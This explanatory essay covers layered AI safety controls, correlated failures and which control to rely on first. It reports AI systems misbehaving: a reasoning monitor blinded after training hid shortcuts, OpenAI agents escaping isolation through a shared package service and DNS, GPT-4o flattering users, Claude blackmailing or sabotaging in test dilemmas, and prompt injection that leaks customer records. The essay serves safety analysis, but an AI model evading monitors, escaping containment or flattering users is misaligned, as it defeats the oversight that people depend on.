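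The training had removed some of the information that the monitor relied on in the model's reasoning. Inspecting the monitor would not have revealed this, because its code, threshold and access to the reasoning were unchanged. A monitor that read only the model's actions would have lost no information, but it might have been worse at recognizing shortcuts to begin with.

A model might also leave things out of its reasoning without any such penalty. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro controls what it writes in its reasoning better than any current model, according to a benchmark created after the model came out. Anyone who relied on reading its reasoning when it came out had no measurement of this ability.

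### Does a control depend only on who can change what comes after it?

| Control | Later change | Measured result | Kind of undoing | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Fine-tuning for another purpose | Weaker refusals in 2023; 90% before and 94% after in a 2026 test | Removed or neutralised | Side effect |
| Trained refusals | Switching on written reasoning | Much weaker refusals with the same weights | Neutralised | Side effect |
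| Trained refusals | Steering towards another trait | Jailbreak success up by as much as 57 points, or down by 50 | Neutralised or strengthened | Side effect |
| Trained refusals | Raising the temperature to 2 | 91.9% of refusals preserved | Partly neutralised | Side effect |
| Saved edit that removes refusals | Supervised fine-tuning | 69% of the effect lost, with the edit almost intact | Neutralised | Side effect |
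| Grok's trained behaviour | Prompt change, May 2025 | Political claims in unrelated replies; no rate published | Neutralised | Deliberate act |
| Grok's trained behaviour | Code update, July 2025 | Antisemitic posts while the update was active, for 16 hours | Neutralised | Accident |
| Monitor that reads reasoning | Penalty applied to the reasoning | Unmentioned shortcuts up from 11.2% to 36.4% | Partly blinded | Accident |

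These cases suggest that a control is only as durable as the restrictions on who can change later stages of the system. For example, the provider of a hosted model can stop users from raising the temperature or adding a steering vector, so the model's trained refusals are safer from those changes than the refusals in a model that anyone can download.

But the rule puts too much emphasis on who makes the change. Only the May change to Grok's prompt was unauthorised. Most of the others were changes that an authorised developer might make for ordinary reasons, such as to get more varied text or shorter answers. Stricter limits on access would not have prevented these failures, but repeating the old tests after each change could have revealed them.

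Later changes don't always undo earlier ones. The saved edits survived reinforcement learning almost completely. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, an informal research note, reports that most of the safety-related traits the team examined in Gemini seem to come from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, not from later stages such as reinforcement learning. The team warns against applying this finding to other models or to future versions of Gemini. Still, both results suggest that a control's durability depends on how strongly a later change works against it, as well as on whether anyone can make such a change.

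The Google case doesn't fit the rule if "after" refers to the order in which the parts of a system act. The monitor reads reasoning the model has already produced, but the damaging change was to the weights, which act earlier. Locking down everything after the monitor would have made no difference. The Grok cases are similar, since the prompt reaches the model before the weights process it.

A control is only as durable as the things it depends on. Trained refusals depend on later training, the prompt, the activations and the sampling settings. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning depends on the model continuing to write down what it is doing. A firewall depends mainly on its own settings and what the approved destinations allow, so retraining the model or raising the temperature doesn't weaken it.

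The company in the example should therefore list what each control depends on and repeat the relevant tests whenever any of those things changes. If an engineer raises the temperature, the company should rerun its refusal tests at the new setting, with several samples per request. If it fine-tunes the agent, it should also retest the monitor on planted cases in which the agent uploads fake customer records without mentioning the upload in its reasoning.

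## Whether layered controls fail independently

Two controls that depend on the same thing can fail at the same moment. This matters because most developers of advanced AI use several controls at once, a strategy that security engineers call defence in depth. A common picture of it is the Swiss cheese model, in which each control is a slice with holes and an accident happens only where the holes line up. As an argument, it has three premises:

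1. Every control sometimes fails.
2. When one control fails, another can catch what it missed.
3. The controls fail independently, so a failure of one makes a failure of another no more likely.

If all three are true, the combined failure rate is the product of the controls' individual failure rates. The first two are reasons to use more than one control, but only independence justifies the very low combined rate.

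Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, illustrate how much the benefit of layering controls depends on whether they fail independently. If ten techniques each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all ten fail together once in 10 billion cases. If they always fail on the same cases, they fail together 10% of the time, which is ten times as often as a single technique with a 1% failure rate.

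### A shared weakness in 5% of cases

Real controls probably fall between these extremes. Suppose the company in the example has a trained refusal, a monitor that reads tool calls, and a filter that scans outgoing files. Each misses 10% of attempts to send customer records outside. If they fail independently, 0.1% of attempts get past all three.

Now suppose that 5% of attempts defeat all three controls for one reason. Perhaps the records are in a file named `test_data`, and all three treat test data as harmless. Each control still misses 10% overall, so testing them one at a time gives the same results as before. In the other 95% of cases, each must miss about 5.3%, and the share of attempts that get through is

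$$0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.053^3 \approx 5.01\%$$

This is about fifty times the independent figure, and nearly all of it comes from the shared weakness.

| Controls | Attempts that get through |
|---|---|
| Three independent controls | 0.1% |
| Three with the shared weakness | 5.01% |
| Four with the shared weakness | 5.00% |
| Three with the shared weakness, plus an independent one that misses 10% | 0.50% |
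| Three with the shared weakness, plus an independent one that misses 50% | 2.51% |

A fourth control of the same kind adds almost nothing here, while a mediocre one that fails for different reasons halves the leaks. Dung and Mai draw the same lesson for research, and would often prioritise a technique with unusual weaknesses over a more reliable one that fails when the others do.

The company could look for a shared weakness by running planted attempts through the whole system. If 5% of attempts get past every control, 100 attempts will reveal at least one failure more than 99% of the time. But the planted attempts have to trigger the weakness about as often as real ones do, and engineers who never thought of `test_data` won't include it. Confirming with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than 0.1% would also take about 3,000 attempts without a failure.

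### Seven alignment techniques and what defeats them

Dung and Mai examined which alignment techniques share failure modes, meaning conditions under which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing. They chose seven techniques and seven conditions, then judged from the literature whether each condition could cause each technique to fail. They ran no experiments and call the analysis exploratory.

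The seven conditions are:

- developers are unwilling or unable to pay what safety costs, including lost performance;
- capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly;
- a model starts pretending to be aligned early in its development;
- AI systems collude;
- something triggers emergent misalignment;
- judging a task is not much easier than doing it;
- alignment training generalises in dangerous ways.

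| Technique | How it works | Conditions that can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | People rate answers and the model learns from the ratings | 5 |
| RLAIF | A model does the rating, following written principles | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong generalization | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | 6 |
| Debate | Two models argue opposite sides before a human judge | 5, and 1 unclear |
| Representation engineering | Developers find and change directions in the activations | 2 |
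| Scientist AI | A system explains and answers questions without pursuing goals | 1, and 2 unclear |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks among weaker models, and a stronger model learns from the results | 2 |

The written discussion is more critical of two of the techniques. It lists extreme capabilities as a failure mode for Scientist AI and says iterated amplification may be prone to both deception and collusion.

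The three cheapest techniques have nearly the same failure modes. RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalization share the same six, and RLHF has all of these except collusion, because people provide its ratings. Dung and Mai conclude that relying on these three alone carries high risk. They describe debate and representation engineering as complementary, since they rate only dangerous generalisation as able to defeat both. However, they know of no highly capable general model trained with debate, and they are unsure whether debate would combine with today's training methods. The techniques that developers can easily combine are mostly those that share the most weaknesses.

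Two techniques that share a failure mode can fail together, but they may not usually do so. The paper also leaves out monitoring, so it provides little information about pairs of controls at different control points. Dung and Mai consider the omitted approaches promising because they work so differently. The company can reasonably infer that a second training method would probably add less protection than a firewall.

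### Errors that coincide without any shared parts

Controls can fail together even if they have no parts in common, because some cases are hard for all of them. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies an older model of software failures to AI systems that write code and check it. For a case $x$, let $b(x)$ be the chance that the builder makes a mistake and $t(x)$ the chance that the checker misses it. If nothing but the case itself connects the two, the average chance that a mistake gets through is

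$$P = \mathbb{E}[b]\,\mathbb{E}[t] + \text{Cov}(b, t)$$

If the builder and the checker fail independently, the probability that both fail is the product of their individual failure rates. When the cases that are hard for the builder also tend to be hard for the checker, the covariance between their failure probabilities is positive, so both fail together more often than that product.

The same formula applies to the company's agent and its monitor. Suppose that for 90% of error logs, the agent wrongly tries to send the log 5% of the time, and the monitor misses 5% of those attempts. The other 10% of logs are harder, perhaps because they identify a customer only by an unusual combination of order and postcode, and both rates rise to 55%. Each rate averages 10% overall, so if the failures were independent, 1% of logs would get out. Instead, $0.9 \times 0.05^2 + 0.1 \times 0.55^2$, or 3.25%,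 do.

Ghanem proposes measuring this with a coincident-failure ratio:

$$\rho = \frac{\text{rate at which mistakes get through}}{\text{builder's mistake rate} \times \text{checker's miss rate on planted mistakes}}$$

A ratio of 1 means the two fail independently, and a higher ratio means they tend to fail together. A ratio below 1 is better than independence, because each is less likely to fail when the other does. In the example, $\rho$ is 3.25. The monitor misses 10% of mistakes planted without regard to difficulty but 32.5% of the agent's own, so a monitor tested only on planted mistakes can look much better than it is.

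Several experiments that Ghanem reviews suggest that the ratio is often above 1. Knight and Leveson compared 27 programs that people wrote separately from one specification, and found the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. Two preprints from 2026 repeated the experiment with coding agents and also found substantial shared failure. An analysis of about 331,000 C programs written by nine language models found that at least 62% were vulnerable and that the models made broadly the same errors.

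Accurate models often agree because both are right, so Goel and colleagues measured how often models agree on mistakes, after adjusting for chance. They found that errors become more correlated as models become more capable, and they argue that this undermines using models to oversee other models. Panickssery and colleagues found a related bias in models used as judges, which recognise their own output and favour it.

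This evidence covers pairs of models writing or judging text and code. Ghanem hypothesizes that models which build, defend and attack the same software fail together, but acknowledges that nobody has measured this directly.

### Which pairs have reason to fail separately

A developer who can't measure $\rho$ can still ask what two controls have in common.

| Pair | What they have in common | Likely result |
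|---|---|---|
| Trained refusal and firewall | The company's idea of what to forbid | Mostly separate failures |
| Agent and monitor built from the same model | Training data, weights and habits of judgement | Many joint failures |
| Agent and monitor from different vendors | Much of the public text both learned from | Some joint failures |
| Two monitors trained on the same examples | Whatever the examples leave out | Joint failures on unfamiliar cases |
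| Monitor and a person who reads its verdict first | The verdict | Joint failures when the verdict is wrong |

A prompt injection that gets the agent to upload records doesn't change the firewall's settings. But if the monitor runs on the same model as the agent, an injection that works on the agent may well work on the monitor too. The company can reduce this risk by controlling what the monitor reads, as Anthropic does when it withholds tool results from Claude Code's action classifier.

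Using another vendor's model helps less than it might seem, because the models may have learned the same tendencies from the same public data. Ordinary software that checks a fixed rule doesn't share those tendencies, but it can detect only some kinds of fault, and no check can correct a wrong rule. For example, if the company mistakenly approves a supplier's site for customer data, it may train the agent to use the site and also open the firewall to it.

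Even a trained refusal and a firewall do not fail fully independently when the agent is capable. If the refusal fails, the agent may search for a flaw in the firewall to finish its task, which makes the firewall more likely to fail too. A stranger's prompt injection could start the same search.

OpenAI's July break-in shows how one component can weaken two barriers. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, the models used an internal service for distributing software packages to pass messages between agents that were supposed to be isolated and to reach the internet. OpenAI has since removed potentially vulnerable shared services and designed its network controls so that compromising one workload or service should not be enough to get out.

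### What correlated layers still add

Extra layers still help unless they fail on exactly the same cases. In the 10% example, three controls with a shared weakness let through half as many attempts as one control. Overlap also has the small advantage of blocking fewer harmless actions. If three controls each block 1% of harmless actions, together they block about 3% when their errors are independent, but only 1% when the errors coincide.

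The benefit requires each layer to be able to block an action by itself. A two-stage monitor doesn't meet this requirement if its second stage can release what the first has flagged.

A layer can also help by raising the alarm after another has failed. On September 20, an agent on a training task that involved search got past its isolation by sending questions to an outside chatbot through DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but staff stopped the work only after 2.5 hours.

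OpenAI has since built a central system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt. It acts on the infrastructure that runs the model, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no stop function. If the central system becomes unavailable, output from frontier research models stops too. A shared component can therefore be acceptable if the models that depend on it stop when it fails.

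### When one layer weakens another

The multiplication also assumes that adding a control does not affect the others. Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning violated this assumption by making shortcuts harder for a monitor to see. Dung and Mai raise a similar worry that representation engineering, combined with training, may teach a model to deceive more effectively.

People can also weaken a control by maintaining it less carefully once other layers exist. Suppose the company has one carefully maintained control that misses 4% of attempts. It adds two more and neglects the first, so that all three now miss 10% each. Only 0.1% of attempts get through if the three fail independently, but 5.01% get through if they have the shared weakness, which is worse than the original 4%.

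It is unclear how often this happens with layered AI controls. Ghanem cites a related experiment in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one and were more likely to believe their code was secure. The experiment did not test an additional safeguard.

### How OpenAI and the International AI Safety Report describe their layers

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, describes four kinds of safeguard: aligning the model, isolating it, blocking dangerous requests or actions, and monitoring. If one fails, the others are meant to prevent the harm, reduce it, or alert someone who can intervene. The emphasis changes as a model moves towards release, as 日本時事新聞 summarises:

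| Stage | Where the model is used | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal use | Employees' ordinary work, outside isolation | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| Public release | Products for people and organisations | Alignment, classifiers and investigation afterwards |

OpenAI therefore doesn't rely equally on all four at any stage. During research it depends mainly on two, because the models haven't finished their safety training and it can't yet count on alignment alone to prevent harm. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) notes that the July incident showed that isolation alone isn't enough either. When employees start using a model, it gains access to the internet, internal messages and source code, so isolation offers less protection.

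OpenAI tests some layers thoroughly. Teams of its strongest models try to break out of the research environment, and it evaluates how easy each model is to monitor. After the September incident, it added blocks at two layers described as independent. But neither the two news accounts nor OpenAI's August statement, which calls its safeguards "reinforcing", includes any measurement of how often layers fail together.

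That statement also points to a possible common cause of failure, because OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. If related models write and review a sandbox, they may overlook the same flaw. Using related models to attack the sandbox is less worrying, since the model inside may also miss a flaw they can't find. This protection would last only until a more capable model arrived.

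The International AI Safety Report's update on safeguards orders its layers by when they act. Bengio and colleagues start with training, followed by safeguards at deployment, such as classifiers, and then monitoring after deployment, including watermarks that help trace AI-generated content. The last layer is society's ability to resist and recover from harm. They say that current techniques are all flawed but that layering them "can offer much stronger protection". This is a more careful claim than multiplying failure rates, but their explanation of layering includes no test of whether the layers fail independently. Acting at different times doesn't guarantee independence either, since a developer could build a deployment classifier from the same model that it trained to refuse.

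A claim of independence would fit in a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system's risks are acceptable. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) treats safety cases as a goal, but says it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. Ghanem's ratio could provide some of the evidence. To calculate it, a developer that already plants test cases to measure its monitor would also need to count the agent's own violations, including those the monitor misses. It could do this by running the agent in a simulated network that records every upload.

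## Arguments over which point to use first

Developers who plan to use several controls still have to decide which to use first and which to trust most. Three answers have serious supporters: training the model to judge well, limiting what it can reach, and trying the easiest reversible change, which is usually a prompt.

### The case for training judgement first

Anthropic makes the fullest case for training in the document it uses to shape its models' character, *Claude’s Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026). The argument runs as follows:

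1. Models meet situations that nobody foresaw.
2. In those situations, a fixed rule often doesn't apply or leads to a bad result.
3. Training can give a model judgement that carries over to new situations.
4. Developers should therefore rely mainly on trained judgement and keep fixed rules for a few extreme cases.

OpenAI partly agrees, writing in *How we think about safety and alignment* that people can't codify all their values and intentions as rules, because many depend on context and culture.

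Askell and colleagues also worry that a model may learn too broad a lesson from a narrow rule. If Claude were trained always to recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional, even when that doesn't serve the person, it might learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person, and act on that elsewhere. The example is hypothetical, but emergent misalignment shows that the effects of narrow training can spread in this way.

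The best evidence for the third premise comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). The researchers put Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional dilemmas where it could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. They compared different sets of training examples.

| Added training examples | Size, in tokens | Misaligned choices |
|---|---|---|
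| None | – | 22% |
| Claude resists similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| Claude resists them and explains its values | About 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | 1% |
| Claude advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

The advice examples resembled the test least, since the user faced the dilemma and Claude had no tools. They also produced the best overall score on a broader automated audit. The quality of the answers mattered a lot. The rate rose to 19% when the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution.

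One objection is that a 1% rate is far too high for some failures. Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour may not match the constitution, and that methods that work now may fail on more capable models.

*Thoughts on Claude's Constitution* (2026), a personal essay by a member of OpenAI's alignment team, gives two more arguments for rules. Many copies of a model each work on a small subtask without knowing its purpose, so they lack information that good judgement requires. For example, one copy of OpenAI's coding agent might compress a file without knowing that another will upload it. The essay adds that people can debate rules, choose one, record the decision and then expect everyone to follow it, including those who disagree.

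A supporter of training can reply that someone still has to apply the rules to new cases. The essay's author accepts this and would have models use moral intuition to interpret rules, but not to make up their own. The two sides still disagree about how many rules to keep. Askell and colleagues favour clear rules when errors are severe, when individual judgement may not be robust enough, or when the lack of a firm commitment would encourage people to manipulate the model. The customer-records rule arguably meets all three conditions.

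The constitution compares teaching a model rules with teaching it judgement. Its argument therefore counts against a firewall only when nobody can specify in advance what the firewall should block.

### The case for containment first

In its article on containment, Anthropic advises developers of agents to contain them at the environment layer first and steer the model's behaviour second. The reasoning has four premises:

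1. Any control that depends on a model's judgement fails some of the time.
2. Attackers can search for those failures, and a busy agent will produce some without an attacker.
3. Some failures do too much damage to accept even once.
4. A limit in the environment works regardless of why the model attempted the action.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives a deeper reason for the first premise. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Developers can prevent this completely, because a database can treat whatever arrives from the form as data and never as a command. A language model has no such separation, so David C thinks developers may never eliminate prompt injection, although they can make it harder. If the remaining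 risk is unacceptable for a system, a language model may be unsuitable.

David C recommends a rule from an online discussion between two developers that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. Bug reports come from the public, so the company's agent would lose access to the customer database as soon as it read one. Instructions hidden in a report then couldn't make the agent access customer records, but the agent also couldn't investigate most invoice bugs. The company could instead have one agent read the report and pass only a ticket number and an error code to a second agent that can query the database.

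One objection is that data can leave by a permitted route, as when files from Cowork reached a stranger's account through an approved address. Anthropic replies that the model's defences had nothing unusual to detect in that case. This reply is not entirely convincing, because the instructions were hidden in a file, and injection classifiers are meant to detect planted instructions. It is much stronger for the internal phishing test, where an employee supplied the harmful prompt.

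Some permitted actions are also ambiguous. Xiang and colleagues describe a coding agent that reads a recommendation to install a package that looks relevant but is malicious. An agent that installs it makes the same mistake as people who follow bad troubleshooting advice from the internet. Xiang and colleagues argue that even a perfect model couldn't resolve such ambiguity without human input, so this objection applies to trained judgement as well as containment.

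The most serious limitation is that the fourth premise applies only where a suitable limit exists. For example, no sandbox can separate good advice from bad. Anthropic accepts that training, prompts and classifiers have to compensate where environmental defences are unavailable.

### The case for the cheapest reversible change first

Developers rarely know in advance which control will be enough, and the third position starts from this uncertainty:

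1. A prompt takes little time to write and can be deleted if it fails.
2. It often solves the problem, and heavier methods often add little.
3. Testing the prompt requires a clear standard of success, which any heavier method would need too.
4. Trying a prompt first therefore risks little and may save a lot.

OpenAI's *Optimizing LLM Accuracy* calls prompting "typically the best place to start" and recommends having at least 20 test questions and an explanation of the failures before moving on. Anthropic gives its customers similar advice but adds that prompting isn't the best way to fix every failed test. Wu asks in *On representation steering* that every comparison start with a prompting baseline. A 400-token instruction adds well under 1% to the computation once a conversation reaches a few thousand tokens. Prompts also did better than most activation edits in the benchmarks that compared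 them.

Simple arithmetic supports the order. Let $c$ be the cost of trying a prompt, $C$ the cost of training, and $p$ the chance that the prompt is enough. If training always works, starting with the prompt costs $c + (1-p)C$ on average, which is less than $C$ whenever

$$p > \frac{c}{C}$$

If a prompt takes one day to try and training takes 30, trying the prompt first saves time on average when its chance of success is more than about 3.3%. At 40%, the expected total time falls from 30 days to 19.

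This calculation leaves out the harm done if the prompt only seems to work. Suppose the company tests its prompt in 1,000 simulated tasks and sees no uploads of customer records. A true failure rate of 0.3% would still produce that result about 5% of the time. That rate would hardly matter for an instruction about tone, but it could be disastrous when each failure uploads customer records.

Another objection comes from OpenAI, which warns against treating prompting, retrieval of extra material and fine-tuning as successive steps, because they solve different problems. Its example is correcting errors in Icelandic sentences, scored with BLEU, which measures how closely the output matches a reference correction. GPT-4 scored 62 with an instruction alone, 70 with three examples in the prompt, and 87 after fine-tuning on 1,000 examples. Even the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo reached 78 after fine-tuning.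 Giving the fine-tuned GPT-4 retrieved examples as well lowered its score by four points, so adding a technique can make results worse.

Those models are now old, and newer ones probably need less help. OpenAI's current guide, *Model optimization*, tells developers that prompting may be all they need. It also says that OpenAI is winding down its fine-tuning platform and has closed it to new users, who can therefore no longer choose fine-tuning over prompting for an OpenAI model.

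### Three meanings of "first"

Anthropic's own texts support all three positions, which are largely compatible because they address different concerns. Starting with a prompt is advice about what to try first, starting with containment is about which control must hold when the others fail, and starting with judgement is about what should cover the cases nobody listed. A team can follow all three unless it has time for only one before launch or one of the controls can't work in its situation. Four cases show how much the choice depends on the situation.

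### A flattering chat product: GPT-4o in April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed it to too much focus on short-term feedback.

OpenAI's fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

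A small invented example shows how a mixture of rewards can tip over. Suppose the main reward gives a flattering answer 0.4 less than an honest one, while users' ratings give it 0.6 more. If the ratings have weight $w$ and the main reward has weight $1-w$, flattery gains

$$0.6w - 0.4(1-w) = w - 0.4$$

Below a weight of 40%, training discourages flattery. Above it, the same two rewards encourage flattery.

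OpenAI's automated tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday, April 27, once the problem was clear, and began restoring the previous model on Monday. *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025) shows the change in wording. The old prompt told the model to match the user's "vibe", while the new one told it to be direct and avoid flattery. An OpenAI employee's post had suggested that the old prompt was responsible, but OpenAI later confirmed that the "vibe" instruction wasn't the cause. A prompt change can therefore reduce a fault that came from training, so its success is poor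 evidence of where the fault lies.

| | System-prompt change | Rollback |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Late Sunday, April 27 | Monday, April 28 |
| Time needed | Quick, according to OpenAI; no figure published | About 24 hours |
| Effect | Reduced much of the harm; no measurement published | Removed the whole update, including its cause |
| Cost to users | None reported | Loss of the update's intended improvements |
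| What remained | The faulty weights | The gaps in testing and in the design of the rewards |

The prompt change was faster than the rollback, but it was a less complete fix. It probably saved OpenAI one to two days, which matters for a product with 500 million weekly users. But about three days had already passed since the rollout began, so better tests would have prevented more harm than a faster repair.

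The rollback also shows that a developer can repair the weights quickly if it has kept a good earlier version. OpenAI had no such easy option in a later case, described in *Where the goblins came from* (2026). Its models had begun to use goblins and gremlins often in their metaphors, because a reward meant for an optional "Nerdy" personality favoured such words. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of those mentioning goblins, and the habit then spread to responses that didn't use the personality.

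GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. Returning to the previous model wouldn't have helped, because it had the habit too. OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt in Codex and published a command that lets users remove that instruction. It also removed the reward from training and filtered out training examples with the offending words.

Starting with a prompt was right in both cases, because each answer usually did little harm and the prompt didn't delay the lasting fix. Containment would not have helped, because permission settings can't block flattery.

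### Dangerous knowledge in a downloadable model

When a model's weights are shared, a prompt or containment fails immediately as a first intervention, because anyone who downloads the model can discard both. Trained refusals don't last much longer. OpenAI accepts that a developer who shares weights should consider how a malicious person could modify them, including by fine-tuning.

The developer has to intervene in the weights, targeting what the model knows more than how it behaves. Filtering the pretraining data is the best-tested way to do this. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, from Anthropic, describes a possible alternative that isolates dual-use knowledge in modules a developer can switch on or off. For a downloadable model, the developer would have to leave those modules out of the published file, since a recipient could otherwise switch them back on.

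A developer who isn't confident in the filtering can keep the model on its own servers, where monitors and access limits still work.

### The coding agent and the customer records

Containment has its clearest advantage here because one failure could expose every customer, strangers can write text that the agent reads, and the company controls the network. The company can't define exactly which sentences identify a customer, but it can block outside connections for any agent that has queried the database and have a person review the blocked messages.

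Training and prompts still reduce the number of attempts, but the company is better placed to build limits than to make the model resist prompt injection. The Frontier Model Forum similarly assigns injection defences to model developers, and sandboxes, least privilege and monitoring to the organisations that deploy agents.

### An advisory agent whose harmful outputs nobody can list

Suppose a company offers an agent that advises people on family, money and work. Advice to leave a job may be good for one person and ruinous for another. A rule against such advice would fail many users, and the company can't evaluate the advice in a sandbox.

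This is the strongest case for training judgement first, although the evidence is less direct than it looks. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude to give thoughtful advice, but their main test measured whether it behaved ethically in its own dilemmas, not whether users received better advice. Training also caused GPT-4o's harmful advice, even though the model had passed the available tests. Harms that nobody can list in advance are hard to test for before launch, so the company needs people to review real conversations afterwards.

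Limits on what an agent can do, such as blocking it from moving money or sending messages, can at least give the user a chance to reject bad advice.

### Five questions that decide the starting point

The four cases have different answers because each depended on a different factor. For the downloadable model, it was who could change later stages of the system, and for the advisory agent, whether anyone could specify the forbidden outcome. For the coding agent, it was the damage from a single failure, and for GPT-4o, how soon users needed a repair. A developer also has to consider who must be able to verify the control, since customers may accept a published firewall rule as evidence but can't inspect a trained disposition.

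| Question | Flattering chat product | Downloadable model | Coding agent | Advisory agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can change what comes after the control? | The provider | Anyone with a copy | The company, if the agent can't alter its own limits | The provider |
| Can the developer specify the forbidden outcome exactly? | No, but people recognise it | Partly, as a list of subjects | The routes, yes; the contents, no | No |
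| How much damage does one failure do? | Usually little, but it repeats across many users | Possibly extreme | Possibly every customer's records | Anything from none to severe |
| How soon is a repair needed? | Within hours | Before release, since none is possible later | Before any data leaves | Quickly, once reviewers find a pattern |
| Who must be able to verify the control? | The provider's testers | Outside evaluators, before release | The company's security staff and its customers | Reviewers who can judge the advice |
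| Where to start | Prompt, then rollback or retraining | Weights: remove the knowledge, or don't publish | Scaffold: permissions and network limits | Weights: train judgement, then review conversations |

The answers can conflict. If the company discovers that its coding agent is leaking records, the need for speed favours editing the prompt, while the possible damage favours a firewall that may take a day to configure correctly. Damage should normally count for more, because a quick fix is worth little if a single failure exposes everyone. In this case the company can avoid the choice by revoking the agent's database password, which takes about as long as editing a prompt, is just as easy to reverse, and doesn't depend on the model following instructions.
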